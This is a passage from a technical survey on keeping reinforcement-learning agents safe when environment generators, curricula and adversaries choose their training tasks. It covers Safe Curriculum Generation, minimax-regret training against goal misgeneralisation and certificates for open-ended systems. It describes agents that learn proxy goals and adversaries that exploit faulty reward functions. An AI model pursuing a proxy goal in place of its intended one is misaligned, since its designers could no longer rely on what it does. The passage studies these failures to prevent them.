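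Bounded drift is a strong assumption for a generator of environments, because the generator is meant to produce steady change. When the environment changes in sudden switches, Ding and Lavaei's budgets grow at most in proportion to the number of switches. If a new course arrives every thousand episodes, that number grows in proportion to M, and the bound on the average excess never shrinks. A designer could impose bounded drift by slowing the generator down. If the nth new course arrived only at episode n², there would be 1,000 courses after a million episodes and more would keep arriving, yet the average excess would still tend to zero, roughly as M^(−1/6). But the waits between new courses would grow without limit, and all the courses would have to fit within a set of states fixed at the start, because the budgets do not measure changes that add new states, such as a new kind of object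 that needs them.

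## Task generators that raise the risk and generators that take it into account

Slowing a generator down limits how often tasks change, but the generator's ranking still determines which tasks come next. The systems described so far rank tasks by reward, regret, novelty or learning progress, and none of these quantities includes how dangerous a task is. If two tasks differ only in how dangerous they are, the generator is as likely to choose the dangerous one as the safe one.

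### Why dangerous tasks score well

In practice, the two courses usually differ in other ways too. Most of these rules favour tasks at the edge of the agent's ability, where it also tends to have accidents. A gap that the robot clears half the time teaches it more than one it always clears, but the robot also falls into it half the time. A rule based on novelty favours a wider gap simply because no earlier course had one.

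A safety constraint can even inflate a dangerous level's regret score. Suppose crossing a hazard earns 100 points and taking the detour around it earns 60. Early in training, the agent crosses the hazard and earns 100. Once the constraint takes effect, the agent learns to take the detour, which is the best it can do within the limit. But if the generator estimates regret by subtracting the agent's currently predicted return from its best past return, as later versions of PLR can, the level's score stays at 40 however well the agent learns the detour. The generator therefore keeps selecting this level, even as it stops selecting hazard-free levels that the agent has mastered.

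Learning progress can be misleading in a similar way. The multiplier λ in a constrained method may oscillate for a while, so that the agent alternates between crossing a hazard and stopping in front of it. Its success rate keeps changing although it learns nothing, and a rule that ignores the sign of the change counts this as rapid progress.

### Goals on top of a hazard

Koprulu and colleagues built a small environment, safety-maze, that shows how a generator can run into this problem. The agent is a point that starts in the bottom left corner of a square. Free strips run along the bottom, up the right-hand side and along the top, with a hazard and some walls in between. The agent loses a point at each step until it reaches its goal, and entering the hazard incurs a cost of 0.25. Each task specifies the goal's two coordinates and a tolerance, which is how close the agent must get. The target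 tasks all have their goals in the top strip, and the threshold D is zero, so the agent should never touch the hazard.

One of the generators they tested is CURROT, which Klink and colleagues introduced in 2022. It starts with easy tasks and moves toward the target tasks in steps, each time picking the task distribution closest to the target on which the agent still earns a sufficient return. It measures closeness by the *Wasserstein distance*. If each distribution is a pile of sand, this is roughly how far the sand has to travel to turn one pile into the other. Total variation distance counts only how much sand has to move, so it treats a goal just below the top strip and a goal at the bottom of the maze as equally wrong, while the Wasserstein distance treats the first as much closer to the target.

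In safety-maze, the shortest path from the bottom strip to the top strip crosses the hazard. CURROT ignores the hazard when it computes distances between goal positions, so early in training it places most goals inside the hazard. These goals are close to the start, so an agent that walks straight to them earns a high return, and CURROT counts the tasks as successes. The agent can either enter the hazard and break the limit or stay outside and fail, much like the agents that froze in front of the first obstacle on POET's hard courses.

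CURROT's final policies in this maze reached every target goal with zero safety cost, but only after many violations during training, which could have damaged a physical robot.

### A cost condition on every task

Safe Curriculum Generation (SCG), the method that Koprulu and colleagues propose, keeps CURROT's structure and adds a condition on cost. In each round it looks for a new task distribution ϱ that solves this problem:

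minimise W₂(ϱ, φ)

subject to V_r(x) ≥ ζ and V_c(x) ≤ D̃ for every task x with ϱ(x) > 0,

and W₂(ϱ, ϱ₊) ≤ ε

W₂ is the Wasserstein distance and φ is the target distribution. V_r(x) and V_c(x) are the expected return and expected cost of the current policy in task x, and ζ is the lowest acceptable return. The last condition keeps the new tasks within distance ε of ϱ₊, a distribution built from tasks on which the agent has recently done well. Without the condition on V_c, this is the problem CURROT solves.

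The learner still has to keep its mean cost over tasks below D, while the generator applies its own threshold, D̃, to each task separately. In the experiments, D was zero, but D̃ was 0.25 in safety-maze and 1 elsewhere, so the generator accepts tasks on which the agent still violates the constraint a little. The generator also has to estimate V_r and V_c from the tasks the agent has already played.

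There may be no task on which an untrained agent meets both conditions, so SCG works in three phases, each with a different definition of success.

In the first phase, SCG keeps a buffer of successful tasks and admits a new task only if its cost is no higher than the median cost in the buffer. For example, if the stored costs are 0, 1, 2, 4 and 6, a new task needs a cost of 2 or less. As lower-cost tasks replace older ones, the median falls, and the phase ends once the median is no higher than D̃. SCG builds ϱ₊ by spreading some probability around each stored task. At first, a task's weight is proportional to how far its cost lies below the median, so with a median of 2, a task with zero cost gets twice the weight of a task with a cost of 1. Later in the phase, tasks with high returns can also gain some weight. SCG spreads the probability more widely around tasks whose cost exceeds D̃, which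 leads the search away from them.

In the second phase, SCG applies the same procedure to reward. A task enters the buffer if its return is at least the median return, and the phase ends when that median reaches ζ. In the third phase, a task must meet both thresholds, and SCG moves the distribution toward φ. In safety-maze, the goals first lie along the bottom strip with generous tolerances, then climb the right-hand side as the tolerances shrink, and finally reach the top. SCG places some goals inside the hazard or the walls, but their tolerances are large enough that the agent can reach them from outside.

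Koprulu and colleagues compared SCG with five existing generators and three simpler baselines. All of them trained the agent with the same constrained algorithm, PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts a multiplier λ during training. "Default" draws tasks directly from the target distribution. NaiveSafeCURROT subtracts the cost from the reward and sets a minimum for the difference, while CURROT4Cost limits the cost and ignores the reward. The results in safety-maze, over ten runs per method, were:

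| Method | Basis for choosing tasks | Violations during training | Final policies on the target tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | No selection | Lowest of all | Optimal in some runs only |
| CURROT | Return | High | Zero cost, full success |
| NaiveSafeCURROT | Return minus cost | Similar to SCG or lower | Highest success in the median run, failure in others |
| CURROT4Cost | Cost | Similar to SCG or lower | Success varies between runs |
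| PLR | Prediction errors | Rise very rapidly | Failure |
| ALP-GMM | Absolute learning progress | Rise very rapidly | Failure |
| SCG | Return and cost | Lowest among methods that reliably succeed | Zero cost, highest success |

PLR's failure is weak evidence against it, because it is designed for a list of separate levels and the goal positions here were continuous. Default probably had few total violations because its agents stayed near the start, where they were safe but did nothing useful.

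The other two main environments simulate a car that senses its surroundings with laser rangefinders. In safety-goal, the car drives to a goal past pillars and hazards. In safety-push, it has to push a box to the goal past a hazardous area with a safe corridor on either side. Judged by the median run, SCG was the only method that combined zero constraint violations with the highest success rate in all three environments. It also had the lowest constraint violation regret, or total violation during training, among the methods that achieved both.

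SCG keeps this total low partly by postponing dangerous tasks. Koprulu and colleagues also measured the violations the policies would have committed on the target tasks at each point in training. By that measure, SCG was the last method in safety-maze to stop accumulating violations. A robot taken out of training early would therefore be less safe on the target tasks than its training record suggests. Even at the end of training, the car in safety-goal still had trouble with some goals just above the hazard, which the mean does not show.

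Other experiments in safety-push removed parts of the method. When SCG started directly in the third phase, it had the most violations of any variant and learned most slowly. When it skipped only the first phase, total violations rose slightly, but several runs ended with unsafe policies. Setting D̃ to 0.5 instead of 1 made the generator stricter. This sometimes reduced violations in training, but they varied more and several final policies had costs above zero, probably because the agent gets too little practice near hazards when the generator keeps it well away from them.

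SCG doesn't guarantee an upper limit on violations. If all the tasks it starts with are dangerous, the agent has to get through several rounds of them before SCG finds safer ones.

### An earlier teacher that caught the learner

Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020) had already used a curriculum for safety in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, but they kept the task the same and changed what happens when the student gets into danger. They compare this to teaching a child to ride a bicycle, first with training wheels, then with an adult running alongside. A teacher program has a fixed set of *interventions*, each made up of trigger states and a reset rule. When the student enters a trigger state, the teacher uses the reset rule to move it to a safe state.

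Two conditions make this safe. During training, the student must be unable to reach an unsafe state without first entering a trigger state. After training, it must not depend on being rescued. The teacher therefore limits the expected number of rescues per episode as well as the expected number of failures, and the sum of the two limits may not exceed the original limit on failures. A policy that meets both limits is still safe without the teacher, even if every former rescue becomes a failure.

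The choice of intervention affects how well the student learns. In a grid world with holes in the ice, a soft reset put the student back one step and a hard reset returned it to the start. Students given only soft resets found the goal but then stopped improving, because they could recover from mistakes in a way the real environment doesn't allow. Students given only hard resets never explored far enough to find the goal. The teacher tried different sequences on 30 students in turn and settled on soft resets first and hard resets later.

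In a second environment, students had to land a spacecraft on uneven ground that they couldn't see. Without a teacher, a student crashed 1,228.8 times on average during training. With the teacher's best sequence, it crashed 1.6 times. The final policies had similar success rates, 90.1 per cent without the teacher and 88.4 per cent with it. But as with SCG's threshold, the strictest protection in training produced a less safe policy. Students that trained only under the more restrictive of the two interventions averaged 1.0 crashes in training but crashed in 30 per cent of their test landings, compared with 10.5 per cent for the best sequence.

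Turchetta and colleagues assume that someone supplies the interventions in advance. The teacher doesn't need to know how to land the craft, but whoever designs the trigger states needs some knowledge of the local dynamics. That is often realistic for a single environment. Aircraft, for example, already have systems that prevent stalls. With POET, someone would have to define new trigger states around the gaps and stumps of every course the program generates.

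### Difficulty levels set by hand

The designers of some benchmarks order the tasks themselves, so researchers can test a curriculum without a generator. Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) built *HASARD*, a set of six environments based on the video game Doom, each with three difficulty levels. They trained one constrained agent on the hardest level for 300 million steps and another on all three levels in turn, for 100 million steps each. In Remedy Rush, where the agent collects medicine and avoids poison while the lights go on and off, the curriculum raised the reward from 6.65 to 18.82 and the cost from 3.89 to 4.90. In Collateral Damage, where the agent fires rockets at enemies among neutral figures, the reward rose from 11.46 to 15.32 and the cost barely changed, from 5.29 to 5.22.

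The curriculum therefore made the agents more capable, but not clearly safer. Direct training had left the Remedy Rush agent overly cautious, and its gain from the curriculum came partly from taking more risk. Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy chose these two environments because the algorithm did much worse on their harder levels than on their easier ones, so the results probably show the benefit of a curriculum at its best.

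In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with simulated robots and added a third option, *transfer*. In transfer, an agent trains on the hardest level without constraints for half of the steps, and a constrained algorithm then trains the resulting policy for the other half. Neither a curriculum nor transfer improved on direct training when a ball had to roll to goals between hazards. When a humanoid had to move forward under a low ceiling, the curriculum helped and transfer did not. Both helped a two-legged walker on a path with hazard zones, where direct training had made the walker so cautious that it left much of its permitted cost unused.

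Transfer worked worst for a two-jointed arm that had to reach a target without touching any of ten hazards. After transfer, every constrained algorithm tested except FOCOPS exceeded the cost threshold of 25. When PPOLag, PPOPID, P3O and FOCOPS trained on this task directly, their costs were between 20.8 and 24.2. An unconstrained policy trained for the full number of steps had a cost of 105.6, so the transferred policies probably started far above the threshold. They also had only half the steps to get below it, and longer training might have been enough. Still, an engineer who lets a reward-driven generator run freely in simulation and adds the safety constraint afterwards follows the same order, and may find the agent's learned behaviour hard to undo.

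Imposing the constraint from the start doesn't prevent violations during training either. Tomilin and colleagues examined four constrained algorithms throughout training on a task in which a humanoid had to stay below a speed limit. All four met the threshold at the end, but only FOCOPS had never exceeded it, and it barely learned to move. Averaged over training, P3O exceeded the threshold by more than the threshold's own value.

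### Finding good solutions without trying catastrophic ones

SCG learns that a task is dangerous from the costs its agent incurs there. That may be acceptable when the damage is a scratch, but not when a single trial can destroy the robot. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, call the stricter problem *selective discovery*, in which a search must find desirable solutions without ever evaluating a catastrophic one. They ask how far this is possible and how many resources it requires for a given level of confidence.

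Ecoffet and colleagues propose two benchmarks. One uses MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that divides solutions into categories called niches and stores the best solution found so far in each. New solutions are mutations of stored ones, so a good picture of a cup might turn into a good picture of a bowl. The experimenter gives the algorithm a list of wanted niches and a list of forbidden ones. It has to reach a high score in all the wanted niches without ever producing a high-scoring solution for a forbidden one, and it can influence the search only by choosing which stored solutions to mutate. They suggest that the algorithm might use the meanings of the niches. If pictures of knives are forbidden, it could mutate pictures of swords less often.

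The other benchmark uses *novelty search*, which rewards behaviour that differs from earlier behaviour. The algorithm must discover as many new policies as possible without ever evaluating one that crashes into a wall. This test is harder in one respect, because a single crash counts as a failure, whereas the first benchmark allows a poor solution for a forbidden niche. To pass, the algorithm must predict from previous policies whether an untried one will crash. These predictions are most reliable for policies that closely resemble earlier ones, but novelty search gives those policies the lowest scores.

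Among the methods above, the teacher in Turchetta and colleagues' method comes closest to selective discovery. If its trigger states surround every danger, it doesn't have to predict what a policy will do, because it intervenes before the policy can do any damage. The interventions in the landing task fell slightly short of this, since there were still 1.6 crashes.

### Without a target or a reliable cost

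SCG needs a target distribution and a cost function specified in advance, and the cost function must be valid in every task SCG might generate. The hand-made curricula have their hardest level as the target, and their designers adapted the cost function to each level. In *CRAX*, for example, the ceiling for the humanoid drops from 1.30 metres to 1.00, and the cost function changes with it. Turchetta and colleagues work with a known environment and known unsafe states. The novelty benchmark has no target, but it needs a reliable way to recognise a crash.

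An open-ended learner such as POET has no target distribution φ. Without φ, SCG has nothing to minimise, and its remaining conditions don't determine which tasks to generate next. It could satisfy them forever by generating only flat ground. Koprulu and colleagues evaluated the final policy on the tasks it was meant for, which would also be impossible without φ.

A designer could replace the target with novelty and keep the cost condition, for example by having POET discard every new course on which the robot falls too often. Such a filter needs many trials. With only one trial per course, a course with a 30 per cent chance of a fall still passes 70 per cent of the time. It takes 59 trials in a row without a fall to be 95 per cent confident that the chance of a fall is below 5 per cent. For the 512 new courses that POET can produce in a round, that could mean about 30,000 trials. These take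 only computing time in a simulator, but with a real robot they would cause many of the falls that the filter is supposed to prevent.

An unreliable cost function is a more serious problem, because it can make SCG's safeguard steer the robot toward harms that the function leaves out. Suppose the function counts only falls, and the generator creates a level room full of lamps, which the robot can knock over at zero cost. The room meets the condition V_c(x) ≤ D̃, and in the first phase SCG gives it more weight than a course on which the robot occasionally falls.

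If the learner has no target either, the generator has to choose tasks by their novelty. A room full of lamps also scores well on that measure if no earlier task contained lamps.

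## Training against an adversary that builds environments

Keeping an agent away from danger can leave it unprepared, as it probably did under the stricter threshold in Safe Curriculum Generation. A generator can instead seek out the agent's failures. Suppose one course in ten thousand has an icy staircase, and the robot falls there every time. These falls barely change its average performance, so training on a fixed distribution may never correct them. An adversary rewarded when the robot fails would keep building icy staircases until the robot learned to climb them.

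*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) makes this argument about an agent's goal. Its theorems concern reward, but part of the reasoning also applies to a separate cost.

### A mouse that learns the wrong goal

In the main example, a mouse searches a maze and earns a point for reaching the cheese. In nearly every training maze, the cheese is in the top left corner. A mouse that always runs to that corner therefore scores almost as well in training as one that looks for the cheese, but it does worse when the cheese is elsewhere.

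The designer's intended goal, or true goal, is for the mouse to collect the cheese. Reaching the corner is a *proxy goal*, a different reward function that rewards similar behaviour in most training levels but very different behaviour in some others. In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent in a new situation keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the proxy goal. The mouse still finds an efficient route through an unfamiliar maze, but the route leads to an empty corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that training could make matters worse if it improves an agent's skills without correcting its goal.

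A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal, as in any maze with the cheese in the corner. A level is *distinguishing*, with margin C, if some policy optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best true return. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment. Misgeneralisation is most likely when α is close to zero, and it matters most when β is close to one.

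### Average return and worst-case regret

Ordinary training approximately maximises the expected return over a fixed distribution of levels. Let ε be the shortfall from the maximum at the end of training, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. By the first theorem, if α ≤ ε, some policy is within ε of the best expected return in training but pursues the proxy goal perfectly in use, where it falls more than βC short of the best true return.

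The theorem holds because a policy that pursues the proxy goal loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on the others, so its expected loss in training is at most α. If one maze in a thousand is distinguishing and ε is 0.01, the corner-seeking mouse has an expected loss of at most 0.001, well below ε. The theorem doesn't show that training will produce this mouse. That depends on which of the two goals the network learns more easily.

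The second theorem concerns the worst case. Let G(π; Λ) be the expected regret of policy π on a distribution of levels Λ. An adversary chooses Λ to make the regret as large as possible, and training looks for the policy that does best against it:

min over π of (max over Λ of G(π; Λ))

Every policy within ε of this minimum is within ε of the best expected return on whatever levels it encounters in deployment. The theorem doesn't depend on α, so it holds however rare the distinguishing levels were in the original training distribution.

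The proof assumes that the policy can see which level it is in. One policy can then act optimally in every level, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero, and a policy within ε of that minimum has a worst-case regret of at most ε. The adversary could have chosen the distribution in use, so the policy's regret there is also at most ε. A corner-seeking mouse can't meet this bound, because the adversary would give it only mazes with the cheese outside the corner. If the adversary only comes within η of the worst case, the bound loosens to ε + η. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within ε of the best return on every possible distribution must be within ε of the minimax regret.

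### Rare levels in three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the argument in three kinds of maze. Cheese in the Corner is the example above. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. The episode ends when the mouse reaches the cheese or the dish. In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns a point for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Most training levels have three keys and ten chests, so collecting every key makes sense. Distinguishing levels have ten keys and three chests, so a mouse that values keys for their own sake wastes time collecting more keys than it can use.

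Distinguishing levels made up between 0.001 and 10 per cent of the training distribution, and the final tests used distinguishing levels. *Domain randomisation*, the standard method, trains on levels drawn from the fixed distribution. The other two methods were ACCEL and the version of PLR that learns only from replayed levels. Both need an estimate of regret, and the experiments compared two. The "max-latest" estimate takes the highest return the agent has achieved on a level and subtracts its current average. The "oracle" estimate uses the true maximum, calculated by searching the maze, which is impossible in most realistic environments.

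| Environment | Domain randomisation | Regret-based methods |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Fails until about 10% of levels are distinguishing | All succeed at 1%, some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a Dish | Succeeds from about 1% | Succeed at some shares where domain randomisation fails |
| Keys and Chests | Fails until about 10% | ACCEL with the oracle succeeds at every share tested; ACCEL with max-latest does worse than domain randomisation |

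ACCEL with the oracle generalised correctly in all three environments even when only 0.001 per cent of the mazes drawn were distinguishing. The experiment's settings imply that PLR would then draw only about thirty such mazes among some three million in a run of Cheese in the Corner. Domain randomisation uses each maze once, whereas a regret-based method can keep the distinguishing ones and replay them, and ACCEL can also make edited copies.

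Training longer with domain randomisation was a poor substitute for regret-based training. In Cheese on a Dish, domain randomisation ran for 1.5 billion steps instead of 200 million. When 0.1 per cent of levels were distinguishing, the agent gradually stopped misgeneralising, as the first theorem would suggest, since longer training reduces ε. When the share was lower, the agent still did worse than agents trained with most regret-based methods for 200 million steps.

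The thresholds depend partly on how easy the proxy goal is to learn. In Cheese on a Dish, the mouse's observation repeats the dish's position six times and gives the cheese's position once, to make the dish easier to learn. When the observation gave each position once, even domain randomisation was fairly robust at small shares. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues put the cheese in each of 122 positions in a single maze, some of the policies trained against an adversary still did badly at certain positions.

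### Regret is hard to estimate

In Keys and Chests, the max-latest estimate of regret is too low. A mouse seldom opens three scarce chests quickly by chance, so its best past return is well below what is possible. With this estimate, the adversary did not favour distinguishing levels as it did elsewhere. ACCEL did even worse than PLR, apparently because editing levels let it follow the biased scores further. The oracle avoids the bias by evaluating 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests for every level.

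In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) studied a simulated robot that navigates by laser rangefinder and found that two common estimates of regret follow the agent's success rate instead. Training therefore keeps returning to levels the robot has already mastered. They propose ranking levels by p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, which favours levels that the agent solves about half the time. This ranking beat both PLR and ACCEL in four test domains.

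However, the rule has a serious weakness against goal misgeneralisation. A mouse that always runs to the corner has a success rate of zero on levels where the cheese is off its path, so p(1 − p) is also zero and the generator skips these levels. The mouse may sometimes reach the cheese by chance, but the levels that would most clearly correct its goal still get the lowest scores.

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) estimates regret from the agent's own predictions instead. The estimate is high when the predicted return falls sharply during an episode, which suggests that the level was harder than the agent expected. It identifies difficult levels, such as mazes in which the agent must fetch a key before it can reach the goal, better than the older estimates do. But impossible levels can also score highly if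 the agent is overoptimistic, so Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved. This rule would also discard a maze that the corner-seeking mouse has always failed.

### What the worst-case theorem takes for granted

The adversary calculates regret from the reward function, so the reward must be correct even in rare levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this assumption and concede that it may well fail there. An adversary can make such an error more damaging. Suppose the program that detects cheese awards one point for cheese but wrongly awards two for a yellow sponge. If the episode ends when the mouse reaches either, a mouse that goes for the cheese has a regret of about one point in any maze that also contains a sponge. Random sampling would rarely produce such a maze, so the mouse would probably keep looking for cheese, whereas a regret-maximising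 adversary would keep producing such mazes until the mouse preferred sponges.

The theorem also covers only a fixed set of levels. In one experiment in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a PAIRED adversary builds levels on a five-by-five grid from walls, lava, monsters and locked doors. A policy with low worst-case regret over these levels may still fail on levels with ice, because the adversary can't build them. In *COvolve* (2026), language models generate both the environments and the policies. If the set of levels is defined as everything such a model might write, it is too large for any adversary to search thoroughly.

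Even within a fixed set of levels, the adversary must be able to reach the distinguishing ones. PLR can only replay levels that the random generator has produced, so it finds no distinguishing levels when α is zero. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could move walls and the mouse but could not make a non-distinguishing level distinguishing. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues let the edits move the cheese as well, ACCEL filled its buffer with distinguishing levels even at α = 0. The designer did not have to know the proxy goal, but did have to let edits change the cheese's position.

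Finally, training has to come close to the minimax solution. Earlier guarantees for these methods hold only if training converges, and nothing ensured that it would. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that provably converges when the agent and the adversary have exactly opposite objectives. The algorithm outperformed earlier methods in two of three environments.

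### When the agent can't see which level it is in

If two levels look the same to the agent but require different actions, no policy can have zero regret in both. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can stop learning. Its example is a T-shaped maze with the goal at the end of one arm. The agent can't see which arm, and its reward is 1 for the right choice and -1 for the wrong one. It can only guess, so its expected return is 0 and its regret is 1. The adversary can also offer ordinary mazes, where the reward is 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so the agent's regret is never above 0.9. A regret-maximising adversary therefore offers only T-mazes, where the agent has nothing left to learn, and the agent never practises on ordinary mazes.

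Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their theorem to such cases by adding a term to the bound. The term is the worst-case regret that no policy can avoid, minus the unavoidable regret on the levels the agent meets in use. If those are all ordinary mazes, the term is 1 − 0 = 1. The theorem then allows a shortfall of 1 + ε on mazes where the return is at most 0.9, so it gives no guarantee on them.

As a remedy, Beukman and colleagues propose solving the game in rounds. After the first round, their method freezes the policy's behaviour in every situation that can arise on the levels the adversary used. The adversary must then choose from the remaining levels, and the agent can change its behaviour only in new situations. Each round preserves the original worst-case guarantee and may lower, but never raises, the highest regret on the remaining levels.

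Beukman and colleagues tested ReMiDi, an algorithm based on this idea, in a game with 64 levers, only one of them correct. In some levels the agent could see which lever was correct, and in others it had to guess for ten times the reward. Even with exact regret, PLR trained its agent almost entirely on the guessing levels, and the agent then failed when the answer was visible. The agent trained with ReMiDi guessed equally well and always pulled the correct lever when the answer was visible. The researchers designed these tests to bring out the problem, which had not been a major one in many earlier benchmarks. They attribute this partly to inaccurate estimates of regret, so better estimates could make the problem more common.

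### Adversaries that look for accidents

An agent can have low regret on reward and still incur a high separate cost. If two robots earn the highest possible return on every course, but one steps around lamps and the other kicks them over, both have zero regret everywhere. An adversary rewarded for regret then gains nothing by adding lamps to a course.

Minimising regret can conflict with a safety constraint. In the earlier level where crossing a hazard earns 100 points and the safe detour earns 60, the detour has a regret of 40, so any policy whose worst-case regret is below 40 has to cross the hazard at least some of the time. A designer could avoid this by measuring regret against the best policy that respects the constraint, but that policy's return is even harder to estimate.

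An adversary could instead maximise the cost directly, but it might then choose accidents that no policy could prevent. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that starts at high speed in an extreme snowstorm. The car loses its grip whatever the driver does, so every policy gets the same score and training cannot distinguish between them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues saw the equivalent problem with reward. When their adversary minimised return instead of maximising regret, about 80 per cent of the mazes in its buffer were unsolvable in most runs, and the agents did badly even on ordinary levels.

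A better target is *cost regret*, the policy's expected cost in a level minus the lowest cost that any policy could achieve there. The second theorem holds for any reward function, including the negative of a cost. Let V(x) be the policy's expected cost in level x and m(x) the lowest achievable cost. A policy within ε of the minimax cost regret then satisfies

V(x) ≤ m(x) + ε for every level x.

If m(x) is at most D − ε in every level, the policy meets the threshold D in each one, no matter how often the generator produces it. This is the strict sense of a constraint over a fixed set of environments, and nobody has to list the dangerous cases. But the result holds only under the theorem's assumptions, and a robot may satisfy the constraint by standing still.

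Feasibility-Guided Exploration, a method by So and colleagues, comes close to this in practice. It assumes deterministic dynamics, so a single safe run proves that a starting condition is survivable. A condition where the agent fails may still be survivable under a better policy. The method trains a classifier to predict which conditions are survivable and gives the agent extra practice on the survivable ones where it currently does worst. It also samples conditions that the classifier still rejects, to find out whether any of them are survivable. With a one-legged hopper, a third of the samples eventually went to a small gap between two platforms, where the robot had to learn a recovery manoeuvre.

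On difficult conditions, the resulting policies stayed safe in over 50 per cent more cases than those of the best existing method, in a comparison that included PAIRED and ACCEL. PAIRED has particular trouble with hard conditions because its two agents may both crash at first, which makes the estimated regret zero. In a toy environment where the agent had to save effort as well as avoid accidents, So and colleagues also combined their method with two constrained learning algorithms. The combination achieved better trade-offs between effort and safety than the same algorithms did with uniformly sampled conditions.

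This approach makes the final policy safer by causing more accidents in training, which is the reverse of what Safe Curriculum Generation tries to do. It suits a simulator, but on a physical robot, an adversary that looks for accidents would quickly increase the constraint violation regret.

### How often a trained policy breaks the limit

A policy trained against an adversary still needs testing, and an average over random levels can hide rare levels where it fails. Rutherford and colleagues therefore test each agent on the levels where it does worst. They run the agent ten times on each of 10,000 random solvable levels and select the few per cent with the lowest success rates. They then run it again on those levels, because some will have scored low only by chance. They measure success, but the same procedure could measure cost.

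In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) calculate lower and upper bounds on the probability that an episode breaks a safety constraint, then generate training scenarios to narrow the gap between them. They first train a policy in the ordinary way and record 1,000 episodes. A neural network compresses each state into a short list of numbers so that similar states lie close together. In this compressed space, the method draws two boundaries, one strict and one generous, around the states from which the policy seems safe. These boundaries are called *barrier certificates*. The policy's safety is uncertain for states between them, so training continues from starting points that tend to lead there.

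They tested the method on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and on CartPole, where a moving cart has to balance a pole. The bounds, with a confidence parameter of 0.001, were:

| Training | Ant | CartPole |
|---|---|---|
| First phase only | 11–41% | 21–48% |
| Second phase, ordinary training | 20–45% | 21–43% |
| Second phase, curriculum adversarial training | 9–24% | 10–19% |
| Second phase, Prashant and Easwaran's method | 9–18% | 10–15% |

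The generated scenarios make the bounds more informative. But if a walking robot may fall in at most 5 per cent of episodes, the policies are still far from safe, because even the lower bounds are above that limit.

The guarantee covers episodes like the 1,000 recorded ones. Prashant and Easwaran assume that all starting states are safe and that episodes in deployment follow the same distribution as those in training. The second assumption is the harder one to justify for an agent that keeps generating its own tasks, although they call it trivial. Moving a tenth of the probability to other episodes can raise the upper bound on Ant's violation rate from 18 to 28 per cent, because each episode either breaks the constraint or doesn't.

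## Does endless novelty rule out safety guarantees?

An *open-ended* system keeps producing things that differ from what came before, so a guarantee based on its past behaviour, like Prashant and Easwaran's bounds, may stop holding. Some researchers go further and argue that a safety certificate issued today can't cover what such a system will produce later. Their argument depends on a particular definition of open-endedness.

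### Novel but learnable

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines open-endedness relative to an observer. The system produces a sequence of *artifacts*, such as obstacle courses, policies or research papers. The observer, which may be a person or a program, studies the artifacts so far and predicts later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's loss, which measures how badly it predicts artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts. The observer has to fix this measure in advance, and the choice determines which features of an artifact count as interesting.

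A system is *novel* if an observer that stops learning at any time t will always meet artifacts that it predicts still worse. For every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

It is *learnable* if a longer history always makes a given future artifact easier to predict. For every t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

An open-ended system is both novel and learnable to an observer. A television showing random static is learnable but not novel, because once the observer knows that every pixel is random, no later frame is harder to predict. If someone keeps switching the television to a new, arbitrary kind of noise, the output may stay novel, but it isn't learnable, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

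A very simple machine can meet the definition, even one that few people would call creative. Suppose a robot arm bolted to a table draws short strokes to the left or right, returning to the centre after each one. Each routine repeats the previous one and adds a stroke in a direction chosen by coin flip. An observer that has watched t routines knows the first t strokes of routine T and must guess the rest, so it gets (T − t)/2 strokes wrong on average. After 10 routines, it can expect 5 errors in the 20th routine and 45 in the 100th, so the arm is novel. After 50 routines, it can expect only 25 errors in the 100th, so the arm is also learnable. Both properties hold however long the arm runs.

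Existing systems are usually open-ended only for a while. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AdA, an agent trained in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible task variants. Its novelty began to level off after about a month. They expect POET to plateau too, once its agents can solve every terrain its parameters can describe.

### Why a certificate might expire

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, adopt this definition and argue that open-ended agents create safety problems that existing methods are unlikely to solve alone. Their argument about certificates comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

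1. However much an observer has seen, the system will later produce something that this observer, without further learning, predicts worse.
2. Certifying a later output as safe requires predicting it.
3. Therefore, a certificate issued today does not cover all later outputs.

One example is a system that makes scientific discoveries. Most of them may be harmless, but some could enable dangerous biological agents, and nobody can tell at the start which discoveries the system will make.

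The premise about novelty follows directly from the definition, but it concerns prediction errors, not harm. Sheth and colleagues measure harm with a separate function, h, which appears in neither of the two inequalities. Their conclusion about harm therefore doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone. They acknowledge this problem in their parallel argument about alignment with human values.

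They also give a formula for the failure of a certificate. Let Mₜ be the observer's beliefs at time t. The estimated risk of a future output A is then

Rₜ(A) = E[h(A) | Mₜ]

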